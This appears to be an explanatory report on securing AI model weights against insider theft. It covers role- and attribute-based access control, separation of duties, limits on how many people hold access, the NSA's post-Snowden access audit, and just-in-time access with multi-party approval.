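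Signed code can leak weights as well. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone who controls the machine runs approved operations in an unintended order that sends out the data. This is much like the problem with a function that returns one weight, and current products have no mechanism to prevent it. The chip could check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the developer could merge small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data alone or in combination. This may make the software more complicated, but the developer can do it without the chip maker's help and without waiting years for new security features in the chips.

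For SL5, RAND imagines a device modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores encryption keys and uses them without ever releasing them. The new device would hold the weights, support only running and fine-tuning the model, and restrict the choice of loss function in hardware, so that nobody could extract the weights within the number of requests it would normally handle in its lifetime. RAND knew of no such device in 2024. Its designers would still have to work out how to keep the weights synchronized across many chips during training and prevent them from leaking through gradients and results.

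## Assigning permissions by role and by attribute

A developer that replaces open files with narrow tools must still decide who may use which tool on which model. Keeping a separate list of names for each file soon becomes unmanageable, since one 90-day training run at the invented developer leaves 90 checkpoints. With role-based access control (RBAC), the developer attaches permissions to roles such as "training operator" and assigns people to those roles. With attribute-based access control (ABAC), the system decides each request when it arrives by applying rules to facts about the user, the resource, the action and the circumstances.

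### How roles work

Ferraiolo and Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally defined RBAC in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). They objected to systems in which anyone who can open a file can also let others open it. In many organizations the employer owns the information, so employees shouldn't be able to pass on access to it. In a hospital, for example, a doctor may prescribe medicine but can't give a nurse permission to do the same. Likewise, a researcher who works with a checkpoint shouldn't be able to share it with a colleague.

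Their model has three rules:

1. A user can act only through a role that is currently active.
2. The active role must be one that the user is authorized to take on.
3. The action must be one that the active role allows.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't guarantee access, because Ferraiolo and Kuhn allowed further restrictions. For example, a trainee might have the supervisor role but be blocked from some of its actions.

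The actions in this model are more specific than reading and writing. A bank teller who records deposits and a supervisor who corrects errors may need to read and write the same files, but they use different programs. A role can therefore allow one program and not the other. Roles can control access to the reviewed functions that replace direct access to weights in the same way. For example, one role could let a safety tester only query a checkpoint, while another lets a researcher fine-tune it.

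*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes RBAC in terms of users, roles, permissions and sessions. A user can have several roles, and a role can have many users and many permissions. On signing in, the user starts a session and activates only the roles needed for the current work. The session has all the permissions of its active roles. An engineer who is both a researcher and a training operator can leave the operator role inactive while studying results, so they can't stop the training run by mistake. In the basic model, users activate their own roles, so a thief with the engineer's account could also activate the operator role unless activation requires approval.

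Roles can also inherit permissions from one another. A physician has all of a health-care provider's permissions and some more, and a specialist adds further permissions to the physician's. This saves work, but it causes trouble if the hierarchy copies the organization chart. *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect* (Franqueira and Wieringa, 2012), a review of how RBAC works in practice, gives the example of a project manager placed above the programmers. The manager would inherit permission to change live software, perhaps without the skill to do it safely. At an AI developer, a chief executive at the top of the hierarchy would inherit access to every model. Sandhu and colleagues solve this by putting such permissions in private roles, from which no other role inherits.

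Ferraiolo and Kuhn also used roles for separation of duties, meaning no single person can carry out every step of a sensitive operation. The usual example is a payment that one person initiates and another authorizes. Under static separation, nobody may hold both roles, while dynamic separation lets one person hold both but not authorize a payment they initiated. Dynamic separation is more flexible, but the system has to check who the person is as well as which role they are using.

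Sandhu and colleagues enforce static separation of duties by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so no one can hold both. The system can also limit how many people hold a role and how many roles include a powerful permission. All these limits depend on each person having only one user identity, because someone with two accounts could approve their own request.

According to NIST, a US standards body adopted a version of RBAC as an industry standard in 2004. Franqueira and Wieringa cite a 2010 estimate that just over half of users in organizations with more than 500 employees would have at least some permissions managed through roles.

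### How attributes work

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) explains to US federal agencies how to assign permissions by attribute instead of by role. An attribute is a named fact with a value, such as a user's job or department, or a file's type or owner. The rules that grant access can also use conditions such as the time, the user's location or the threat level.

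A request then goes through four steps:

1. The user asks to do something with a resource, and a program called the enforcement point holds the request.
2. A second program, the decision point, finds the rules that apply and looks up the attributes they mention.
3. The decision point evaluates the rules and answers yes or no.
4. The enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) doesn't require anyone to name the user in advance. If an attribute changes, the next access decision can change even though the rule stays the same. Role-based access control (RBAC) is in some ways a special case of ABAC in which the only attribute that counts is the user's role.

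Suppose the invented developer wants to let pretraining engineers read checkpoints of their own current run if they use a managed device and have an open ticket. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and a managed device is a computer the company's security staff control. "Read" here means that a reviewed function may load the checkpoint for the engineer, who still can't open the file.

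With role-based access control (RBAC), an administrator creates a role called "pretraining engineer, run 12", gives it permission to read the checkpoints of run 12, and assigns that run's engineers to it. When run 13 starts, the administrator has to create another role and move people into it. The role contains no information about the device or the ticket, so a separate system has to check those.

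With ABAC, a single rule covers every run:

```
ALLOW if
  user.job        = "pretraining engineer"
  action          = "read"
  resource.type   = "checkpoint"
  resource.run    = user.current_run
  device.managed  = true
  ticket.status   = "open"
  ticket.owner    = user.id
  ticket.run      = resource.run
OTHERWISE DENY
```

The last three conditions all come from the words "with an open ticket". If the rule checked only that the engineer had some open ticket, an unrelated one, such as a request for a new keyboard, would meet that requirement.

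### Role explosion

Suppose a developer with 1,000 staff tries to cover every case with roles alone. It has 8 teams, 6 model families, 4 stages (in training, in testing, in service and retired) and 3 actions (query, fine-tune and copy). One role for each combination makes 8 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 576 roles. If the roles also had to distinguish managed from unmanaged devices, and people with a ticket from people without one, the total could reach 2,304.

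Many of the 576 roles would stay empty, but the developer can't replace them with 8 + 6 + 4 + 3 = 21 simple roles. A session combines the permissions of all its active roles. Someone with one role for the testing team and another for model family B would get everything either role allows, when the developer meant to allow only what both roles allow. ABAC can use the same 21 values as attributes because a rule can require several at once.

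Security researchers call this problem role explosion. Franqueira and Wieringa found several causes in the literature. People with the same job may need different permissions because some are on probation, work at another branch, or work on different data. If doctors may see only their own patients' records, a strict RBAC system may need a role for each doctor, just as the invented developer needs one for each training run. Permissions that depend on changing conditions, such as the time of day, add more roles. In extreme cases, an organization has more roles than users.

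Repetition can quickly increase the number of roles even without such conditions. *ARBAC Policy for a Large Multi-National Bank* (2011) gives each of 18 branches the same 33 roles, for a total of 594. It is a sample policy written for research, so it isn't evidence of how many roles real banks have.

RBAC saves the most effort when an organization has many users, high turnover, and roles that rarely change, according to a marketing survey that Franqueira and Wieringa cite. An AI developer may well have high turnover, but its models and projects change too fast for roles tied to them to stay stable.

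### What role mining can and can't do

A developer that already has a tangle of individual permissions can use software to look for roles in it, which is called role mining. The software takes a list of who holds which permission and looks for groups of people who share a group of permissions. Tripunitara (2024), in *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration*, illustrates this with five users and five permissions:

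| User | Permissions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4 |

Users 0, 1 and 2 all have permissions 0 and 2, so those two permissions can form one role. Users 0, 2 and 3 share permissions 0 and 1, which can form a second. The third role contains only permission 3, and the fourth contains only permission 4. Four is the smallest number of roles that gives all five users exactly the permissions they had before.

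Finding the smallest number of roles is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input. Unless P equals NP (a famous open problem), no fast method can guarantee a reasonably close answer either. Real permission lists are often easier than the worst case. An older method that removes redundant entries completely solved 7 of the 10 earlier test inputs that Tripunitara tried, but only 3 of the 37 newer ones. Tripunitara's own method found the exact minimum for more than half of the newer inputs. For the rest, it found a small number of roles that might not be the smallest.

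For a developer protecting weights, having the right roles matters more than having few. Role mining in this strict form preserves every existing permission, including those that people should never have had. The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (2022) describes how methods that look for a minimal set of roles may produce roles that contain errors and may not match any actual job. It also describes a statistical method that produced meaningful roles and flagged mistaken permissions. However, the errors in that method's artificial test data were spread evenly, and nobody knows how many errors real permission lists contain.

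*Mining Domain-Based Policies* (2023) reports that mining ABAC rules from existing permissions is also NP-hard. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work which found that no mining algorithm produces a completely accurate policy, so people have to revise the result. Mining a list of who may read the files would also miss the indirect routes to the weights. Mining can produce a first draft, but someone who knows the work has to decide what each role needs.

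### What ABAC costs

With RBAC, an administrator can look up everyone who holds a role and everything the role allows. ABAC has no such list. Ferraiolo and colleagues say that finding out who can reach a file may require simulating a request from every known user. At the invented developer, 1,000 staff, 90 checkpoints and 3 actions make 270,000 requests. Testing each one with and without a managed device and a valid ticket, in every combination, raises the total to 1,080,000. A computer can run them all, but the results are valid only until somebody's attributes change.

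Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010), in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control*, say that simulating an attribute-based access control (ABAC) system may require applying a large set of rules in exactly the order that the real system does. They think this can make it impossible to work out how much damage someone in a given job could do. But ABAC is easy to set up, while designing a good set of roles can take many months.

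Wrong attributes are more dangerous because they can grant access without any sign of a fault. If the personnel system still lists an engineer's old project as current, the rule above lets the engineer in, and the log shows an ordinary approved request.

People who control attributes can also reach the weights indirectly. In the example, the training software might label each checkpoint with its run. An engineer who can edit that software could label another team's checkpoint as part of their own run, and the rules would then allow them to read it. The access graph should therefore include everyone who can change a label, job title or ticket that the rules rely on.

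Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend preventing users from changing attributes to influence decisions about their own access. A separate authority should set each kind of attribute, for example the security office for clearances. A digital signature can tie a file's attributes to the file, which makes tampering detectable. Systems that store copies of attributes to save time also need to refresh them, or they may base decisions on outdated information. These measures do not protect against an authority entering the wrong value.

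The guide warns that ABAC may cost more to build and run than it is worth, and suggests starting with a limited set of well-documented resources. Weights are a good place to start once the developer has its inventory of copies.

### A few broad roles, narrowed by attributes

The common compromise is to let roles set a user's maximum permissions and use attributes only to reduce them. Kuhn and colleagues call this a role-centric design. A user gets only the permissions that are in an active role and that the attribute rules also allow.

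One proposal is to base roles on facts that rarely change, such as a person's position, and leave the rest to rules. With ten yes-or-no attributes, four stable and six that change often, a developer using only roles or only rules might need a separate role or rule for each of the 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. The combined design needs at most 2^4 = 16 roles and 2^6 = 64 rules.

The design also limits the damage from wrong attributes. A mislabeled checkpoint might let a safety tester query the wrong model, but it couldn't let the tester copy the model if the tester's role doesn't include copying. A reviewer can find the most that any employee can do with their own permissions by reading only the role list. The design loses some of ABAC's flexibility, since no rule can give people anything outside their roles. A very broad role also gives little protection. If "researcher" covers every model,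 one bad label can expose any of them, so the developer might give its most dangerous models a role of their own.

The hypothetical developer could replace its 576 combinations with six roles. The matrix omits permission to query the ordinary internal version of the model because all staff have it.

| Action | Researcher | Training operator | Inference operator | Safety tester | Security engineer | Executive |
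|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open or download weight files | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Query versions without safety filters | Own project | No | No | Assigned models | No | No |
| Run reviewed functions that use the weights | Own project | No | No | Assigned models | No | No |
| Start or stop training jobs | No | Assigned run | No | No | No | No |
| Put an approved model into service | No | No | Assigned sites | No | No | No |
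| Request a new full copy | No | Assigned run | Assigned sites | No | No | No |
| Approve a new full copy | No | No | No | No | Yes, with an executive | Yes, with a security engineer |
| Assign people to roles | No | No | No | No | Permissions team only | No |
| Review access logs | No | No | No | No | Log team only | No |

Pretraining engineers belong to the researcher role, and the rule about runs, devices and tickets narrows what they can do with it. "Own project" and "assigned" in the other cells stand for similar rules. Executives approve copies, as RAND requires at SL3, but they can't use the weights any more than other staff can, because a senior title makes them more obvious targets without giving them a reason to run experiments.

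Unless the tools enforce the matrix, it won't describe what people can actually do. For instance, the tools have to let the training operator start jobs only with approved code.

### Which duties to separate

The security engineers appear in two separate teams because of a division that Sandhu and colleagues found in many successful mainframe systems. An operator could use all the resources but not change permissions, a security officer could change permissions but not use the resources, and an auditor could read the logs. At the invented developer, different people need to hold the two duties in each of these pairs:

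| First duty | Second duty | What one person could do with both | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request a full copy | Approve it | Send the weights to a place of their choice | Dynamic |
| Write code that runs beside the weights | Approve it | Add a line that copies the weights | Dynamic |
| Assign roles | Use the weights | Give themselves more access | Static |
| Assign roles | Review access logs | Let in an accomplice and ignore the evidence | Static |
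| Label checkpoints | Use checkpoints | Relabel another team's checkpoint as their own | Static |
| Manage decryption keys | Manage stored weight files | Take a file and decrypt it | Static |

Ferraiolo and Kuhn warn that static separation can be too rigid and cost more than the losses it prevents. For the training code, it would mean dividing the 90 engineers into people who only write and people who only review. Dynamic separation lets them all do both, as long as nobody approves their own change. Static separation makes more sense for the people who assign roles, since there are only a few of them and they rarely need to use the weights.

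Inheritance can undo these separations. If a "head of infrastructure" role inherits from both the key-management role and the storage-management role, its holder has both duties even though no one assigned them directly. Sandhu and colleagues let each organization decide whether a senior role may break a separation this way. For model weights, the developer should forbid it, because the senior account would be the most useful one for an attacker to steal.

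Someone also has to control the roles that control all the others. Sandhu and colleagues give this job to a single chief security officer, which keeps the model simple but lets that officer give anyone any role or remove a separation. At the invented developer, each of the four identity administrators has similar power and can use it alone. Requiring a second person to approve every change to roles, rules and separations would prevent an administrator from making these changes alone, though two administrators could still make such changes together.

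## Deciding how many people may hold access

The role matrix for the invented developer sets out what each role may do, but not how many people may hold it. Each additional holder gives an attacker another target, but if there are too few, nobody may be available when something breaks.

### RAND's limits

At SL3, RAND restricts everything beyond ordinary querying to people with a concrete need, and it sets a maximum for three kinds of access:

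| Kind of access | Maximum number of people | What one dishonest holder could take |
|---|---|---|
| Running any code on the weights, with a cap on output | 100 | A small amount of data each month |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 | Whatever they can memorize, write down or smuggle past the search at the door |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 | The full weights, if the people who approve copies fail to stop it |

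The limits are tighter for kinds of access that could do more damage. They don't depend on the size of the company, and RAND gives no calculation behind them. One person can have more than one kind of access, so a developer that fills every place could have from 100 to 170 people with access.

The limit of 100 people is also hard to reconcile with RAND's example of 50 accounts with an output quota. Twice as many accounts could remove the four-bit copy of the hypothetical developer's model in half the time, or two and a half months.

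These limits cover only people with permission to use the weights. They leave out people with only indirect access, such as most of the 90 engineers who write the invented developer's training code. To know its real exposure, a developer should compare the limits with its full list of people who have effective access, 110 in the example.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is cut aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others called cuts of that size unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND doesn't report how many experts took each side. Its own limits fall between the two positions, allowing 20 people to copy the weights and up to 100 to run code on them.

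Part of the dispute depends on what counts as access. RAND says that narrower interfaces can ease the conflict between security and productivity considerably.

### The probability calculation

A simple calculation supports the experts who want a small group. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming compromised, whether through bribery, threats or a stolen account, and that one person's chance doesn't depend on anyone else's. Each person then has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year safely. For a group of n people, the chance that all of them do is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

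```
1 - 0.999^n
```

For 500 holders this comes to about 39%, for 50 holders about 5%, and for 20 holders about 2%. The 0.1% is only an assumption, so it is worth seeing how the results change with a lower or higher figure:

| Holders | If each person's yearly risk is 0.01% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
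| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

When the chance of at least one compromise is small, it is close to the number of holders multiplied by each person's risk. Halving each person's risk, for example through better screening or accounts that are harder to steal, then helps about as much as halving the group. The risk also builds up over time. If each holder's risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one compromise within five years is about 92% for 500 holders, 22% for 50 and 10% for 20.

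The right figure depends on the attacker. Delaney and colleagues report that even leading developers admit they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as people working with a foreign intelligence service. Against such insiders, a figure of 0.1% may be far too low, and even a group of 20 could be a serious risk.

Compromising an account also doesn't always let an attacker steal the weights. An attacker who takes over an account with a small output quota gets much less than one who takes over an account that can copy the weights. If copying requires two of the 20 holders to act together, the chance that an attacker compromises at least two of them in a year is only about 0.02% under the same assumptions.

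### Shared weaknesses and targeting

The calculation assumes that compromises are independent, which they aren't. All the holders may use the same sign-in service, the same model of laptop and the same help desk. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that a flaw in the sign-in service lets an attacker take over every account at once. The yearly risk for 20 holders rises from 2% to 3%, and removing people can't bring it below 1%.

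Shared weaknesses can also make the original estimate too high. If each person's 0.1% risk came entirely from one shared flaw, the chance of a compromise would be 0.1% for a group of any size. In practice, the risk is partly shared and partly personal, and limiting the number of holders reduces only the personal part.

A smaller group is also easier to target. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups that spend up to $1 million on an attack. Spread evenly, that budget is $2,000 per person if 500 people have access and $50,000 per person if 20 do. An attacker who knows the 20 names can study each person's debts, family and home computer. But an attacker facing 500 people doesn't have to spread the money evenly and can look for the most vulnerable person.

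The cut from 500 to 20 still lowers the overall risk unless the extra attention from attackers makes each remaining holder about 25 times as likely to be compromised. That seems like a large increase, but it may be possible when the attacker is a state. For a cut from 50 to 20, an increase of only two and a half times would cancel the benefit. So the case for going from hundreds of holders to dozens is strong, but the case for going from dozens to the low tens depends much more on how well the developer protects the people who remain.

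A small group is easier to screen and protect, too. At SL3, RAND wants everyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems to have extensive screening every six months. That means 1,000 screenings a year for 500 people but only 40 for 20. At SL5, RAND adds proactive personal protection for people who handle sensitive material, which would be hard to provide for hundreds of staff.

### Keeping enough people on call

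Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or slightly more than four people working 40 hours each. If a job always requires two people, it takes 336 hours, so the developer needs at least nine people before allowing for holidays and illness. Separate teams for training and for the public service would need 18 people in total, just under RAND's limit of 20 people who can copy weights.

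Staff on call from home can cover more hours, but they still need time off. If the group is too small, members may share accounts or set up unofficial ways in, and then the official count of people with access will be wrong.

Most urgent work doesn't require copying the weights. RAND's SL2 calls for a qualified team to be available around the clock to respond to security breaches, but the team can investigate logs and disable accounts without being able to copy the weights. Someone restarting the public service needs a tool that loads an approved model, but doesn't need to be able to send that model elsewhere. New full copies are usually planned, for example when a data center opens, so they can wait for office hours.

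The invented developer could therefore set a separate limit on how many people hold each kind of access. It might let four training operators and four inference operators request copies, and give a larger on-call team only the tools for restarting jobs. Eight people could then request copies, well below RAND's limit of 20.

### Sensitivity levels in the SL5 draft

How much a developer can trust each holder matters as well as how many there are. The five sensitivity levels that Thiergart and colleagues propose for staff positions run from SenL-1 to SenL-5. A developer reviews each position's level once a year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. The requirements become stricter with each level:

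| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | For ordinary company access: baseline checks, a confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, and new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | The same kind of agreement, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits, as at SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references, notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person approval |
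| SenL-5 | For custodians of the weights: intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems, special custodian rules, restrictions after they leave, and new screening every 13 months |

Staff at every level fill in a detailed background form modeled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. A developer must check the answers against private sources it may lawfully use. RAND recommends rescreening staff every six months at SL3. The draft calls for less frequent rescreening at its top level, although continuous monitoring may also trigger a new screening.

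The draft's personnel rules don't set a maximum number of people for any level, but its building rules make a very small group of custodians impractical. Everyone who uses the protected network has to work in a physically hardened area called a Red Zone. People at SenL-5 may enter one unescorted, but everyone else, including a researcher at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 holder beside them continuously. Two authorized people must be present at all times.

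A Red Zone that operates around the clock would thus need at least nine custodians just to keep two in the room, and more if many researchers needed escorts. With several sites, the total could easily exceed the low tens. The developer could approve more custodians, all of whom would need the highest level of trust, or let fewer researchers in. The draft doesn't say how to weigh these options.

Thiergart and colleagues describe their levels as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but they doubt the levels will be enough against the most capable nation-states. One of their main open questions is whether developers need government help with vetting. They also haven't settled how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow enough monitoring.

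Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also see a role for government, arguing that private companies can't provide the counterintelligence needed to detect state-sponsored infiltration. Their agenda, based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, includes better background checks for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. But the participants didn't rank those checks among their top ten priorities, which include confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware for weights. Such hardware would let a developer rely less on individual staff.

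### What happened when the NSA tried to cut access

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to reduce the number of people with powerful access after Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took a large number of classified documents. In June 2013 the agency began Secure-the-Net, a set of security measures that eventually numbered 40. That August, the NSA's director announced a deep cut in system administrators, the staff who maintain and configure computer systems.

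The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) gives an outside account of what followed. Congress requested the audit. From the 40 measures, the auditors chose seven they considered especially important for limiting insiders, and they visited four sites between January and July 2016.

The Department of Defense Inspector General put the number of stolen documents at about 1.5 million. It found that the agency had carried out two of the seven measures effectively and two partially. One of the successes was counting its system administrators and removing privileged access from users who didn't need it. Privileged access here means any access beyond what normal work on a system requires. Government Executive (2017) reported that four of the seven steps had been implemented, but didn't mention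 that two of them were incomplete.

The agency failed to reduce its total number of privileged users. Before the effort began, it didn't know how many it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had when the auditors asked for it. They couldn't document the number of privileged users before and after the supposed cut, or the number removed.

Between July and September 2013, the agency took privileged access away from only some of its privileged users and made them justify by email why they should get it back. Its records nevertheless listed the reduction as complete in July. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the agency should have used the resulting count as a baseline for making cuts, but it reported the baseline itself as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily through May 2016.

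Much the same happened with data transfer agents, people whom the agency allowed to move data on removable media such as USB drives. The agency had kept its list of agents by hand, and the list became corrupted in the months before the breach. In January 2014 officials told everyone who wanted this permission to apply for it. They compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that they admitted they couldn't support, called the difference a reduction, and marked the work complete in March. Over the next 12 months, the number of approved agents rose.

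An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose the invented developer had guessed that 150 people could reach its weights, then counted properly and found 110. It would have corrected its guess by 40 without removing anyone's access. To show a real cut, it would need to save a dated list of the 110 people, remove some of them, and count again using the same definition of access.

The NSA replied that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that its needs changed daily with world events. It also said no measure could remove all risk from insiders. The auditors accepted that last point but maintained that the agency could have done more. They recommended regularly comparing the number of privileged users with the number its work required. The public version of the audit blacks out the user counts, so outsiders know that the number rose but not by how much.

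## Granting access only when needed and for a limited time

Most people who need access to model weights use it for only a few hours a month. Just-in-time access turns the permission on only for those hours. An eligible user is someone who may request a permission but doesn't currently have it. A system has zero standing access if nobody has permission to it that is always active.

A developer doesn't have to apply this to everything. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter of Google's 2020 book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, gives the example of a company that allows no permanent access to its most sensitive data but opens its public data to all staff. "Zero" also usually refers only to people's access. The training program still has to be able to read the weights at any hour, and the invented developer's four identity administrators could still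 give themselves access unless a second person has to approve the change.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at the invented developer wants to find out why the model from training run 12 has become worse at arithmetic. The work requires reviewed functions that load one of the run's checkpoints. The researcher's access goes through eight steps:

1. Some months earlier, the project lead proposed the researcher for the researcher role and the permissions team agreed. That made the researcher eligible but didn't open anything.
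2. The researcher chooses the checkpoint, the functions and the length of the session, and names the ticket that describes the problem.
3. A program checks the request against rules that the permissions team wrote, and refuses it if any condition fails.
4. A second person decides whether the work really needs this access now.
5. A program called a credential broker issues a temporary credential that works only for the approved functions and checkpoint.
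6. The researcher works while the tool logs every call. The security team can end the session early if something looks wrong.
7. When the time is up, the permission ends automatically. The researcher has to make a new request to continue.
8. A member of the log team compares what the researcher did with what the ticket described.

Anthropic described a short version of this cycle in May 2025. An employee who needs access to model weights must sign in with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

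The second person might see a request like this:

```
requester = researcher 41
resource  = run 12, checkpoint 58
action    = run reviewed functions
length    = 2 hours
ticket    = 8841 (arithmetic errors, run 12)
```

A program can check the ticket number against the attribute rules, which it couldn't do with a sentence such as "debugging the model". Barrett and colleagues call this a structured justification. If the program refuses a request, they recommend not telling people with few privileges why, since an attacker could use the explanation to work out the rules. People with somewhat more access can get a code to give to support staff, who look up the reason.

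The credential should expire much sooner than the session. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025), which deals with automated software builds, describes brokers that issue credentials valid only for minutes and only for the approved task. Many such credentials are signed tokens. The storage system checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the broker, so the broker cannot directly cancel a token it has issued. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) therefore recommends that tokens last 5 to 15 minutes and that the broker stop issuing new ones once the reason for access no longer holds.

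With ten-minute tokens, the researcher's software would collect 12 of them during a two-hour session. If the security team ended the session early, the last token would stop working within ten minutes. In that time, a thief with a token that allows copying could move 75 GB at one gigabit per second. With a one-hour token, the thief could move 450 GB, more than the 250 GB four-bit copy of the hypothetical model.

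In its *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6*, from February 2026, Anthropic says that privileged cloud identities have to authenticate again every hour. It also rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved networks, so that a thief can't use a stolen token from their own machines. Anthropic still listed both measures in August, along with two-party approval, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report.

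How much the reviewer can learn afterwards depends on the tool the researcher used. A log of reviewed functions shows which function ran on which checkpoint. If the researcher had an open command line, the log might show little more than that a session took place. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record such sessions, such as those that save a history of commands. Even a complete transcript can be hard to audit, because some programs constantly redraw the screen and the reviewer has to replay the session to read it.

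The reviewer also needs to understand the work. Teammates can spot a well-disguised action, such as a colleague repeatedly opening something they don't need, but may be friends with the person they are checking. A central security team is more distant and can connect odd events across several teams, even when each event looks harmless alone. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, teams typically review their own use of emergency access, while the search for break-ins is usually centralized. Structured justifications let software do part of the comparison, for example by flagging a session on run 13 when the ticket was about run 12.

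### How much exposure the time limit removes

Suppose 60 of the invented developer's staff have standing permission to run reviewed functions on the weights. Over a year of 8,760 hours, their permissions are active for 60 × 8,760 = 525,600 account-hours. If each person instead gets four two-hour sessions a month, the total falls to 60 × 4 × 12 × 2 = 5,760 account-hours, or about 1% of the original.

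Much of the gain depends on keeping sessions short:

| Arrangement for 60 people | Account-hours a year | Share of standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 525,600 | 100% |
| Four 24-hour sessions a month each | 69,120 | 13% |
| Four 8-hour sessions a month each | 23,040 | 4% |
| Four 2-hour sessions a month each | 5,760 | 1% |

If a developer grants everyone a full day of access to avoid repeated requests, but the work takes two hours, each person can reach the weights for 12 times as long as necessary. Automatic renewal would be worse, because access might never end.

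The average also understates exposure during working hours. With two-hour sessions, fewer than one of the 60 permissions is active on average, counting nights and weekends. But if all the sessions take place within 2,000 working hours a year, about three are active at a time during those hours. A thief who takes over one of the 60 accounts during working hours then has about a 5% chance of finding its permission active, compared with 100% under standing access.

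### What the time limit doesn't stop

Limiting the hours of access reduces the risk of theft by a smaller proportion than it reduces the hours, because an attacker can wait for the next session. If a researcher has four evenly spaced sessions a month, malicious software on their laptop waits at most about eight days. Once the researcher signs in with their security key, cites a valid ticket and gets approval, the software sends its own commands through the open session. A rule that blocks stolen tokens used from outside networks doesn't help, because the commands come from the researcher's own device on an approved network.

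How much the attacker can take depends on what the session allows. If it allows copying, the attacker can move 900 GB in two hours at one gigabit per second, which is most of the 1 TB original and more than three times the size of the four-bit copy. Under RAND's example limit of 400 KB an hour, the attacker gets 800 KB in the same time. Time limits therefore protect weights best when the session's tools are also restricted.

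Expiry also does not affect files that someone has already copied. If the researcher saved a checkpoint to a server outside the access system, anyone who can use that server can still read it after the session ends. The developer has to find such copies through its inventory or prevent people from making them.

The hardest case is an eligible insider who requests access through the normal process. A researcher who wants to sell the model can cite a genuine ticket and wait for approval. Anthropic counts people who can request access this way among the insiders its current protections aren't designed to stop. The request leaves a record with the researcher's name, which may deter some people. But all 60 staff still belong on the developer's list of people with effective access, although their path to the weights on the access graph now requires a second person.

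### Who should approve a request

Multi-party authorization requires an attacker to compromise more than one person. If each person independently has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming compromised, as assumed earlier, an attacker has about a 6% chance per year of compromising at least one of the 60 researchers. If any of the 60 can approve any other's request, the attacker needs two of them, and the chance falls to about 0.2%. If only five people outside the group can approve requests, the attacker needs one of the 60 and one of the five, and the chance is about 0.03%.

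Those five should know enough about the research to judge a request. A colleague on the same project can tell whether checkpoint 58 is relevant to the arithmetic problem, while a security engineer may be able to check only that the form is complete. But the colleague may find it hard to refuse someone they work with and may owe a favor. The invented developer could use project colleagues for ordinary sessions and keep its stricter rule for full copies, which need approval from both a security engineer and an executive. No one should approve a request from their own boss.

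For the highest security level, Thiergart and colleagues include multi-party authorization under the name dual authorization (control AC-3(2) in NIST's catalogue of security controls). The developer chooses which actions it covers, with emphasis on those involving the protected models or the keys that encrypt them. For any operation on the weights, at least one of the two people must be a custodian at SenL-5, the draft's top sensitivity level for staff. Thiergart and colleagues consider the control particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff well enough to rule out sophisticated adversaries.

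NIST also suggests rotating who approves requests to make collusion harder. If one person approves all of a researcher's requests, the researcher has to win over only that person. If the system picks one of five approvers at random, each request has a one-in-five chance of going to a researcher's sole accomplice. This protection fails if the researcher can cancel and resubmit a request until it reaches the accomplice.

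The SL5 draft allows two ways of enforcing the rule. One is an approval workflow, in which software waits for the second person before it acts. The other is cryptographic split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of the information needed to use a key. An administrator who controls the workflow software might be able to skip the approval, but with split knowledge they would still lack the other person's part of the information.

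### How approvals fail

Approvers may grant a request because refusing is awkward. Barrett and colleagues warn that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager, a senior engineer or "someone standing over their desk". They say a company should make sure people can say no before it builds a multi-party approval system, because the system has little value otherwise.

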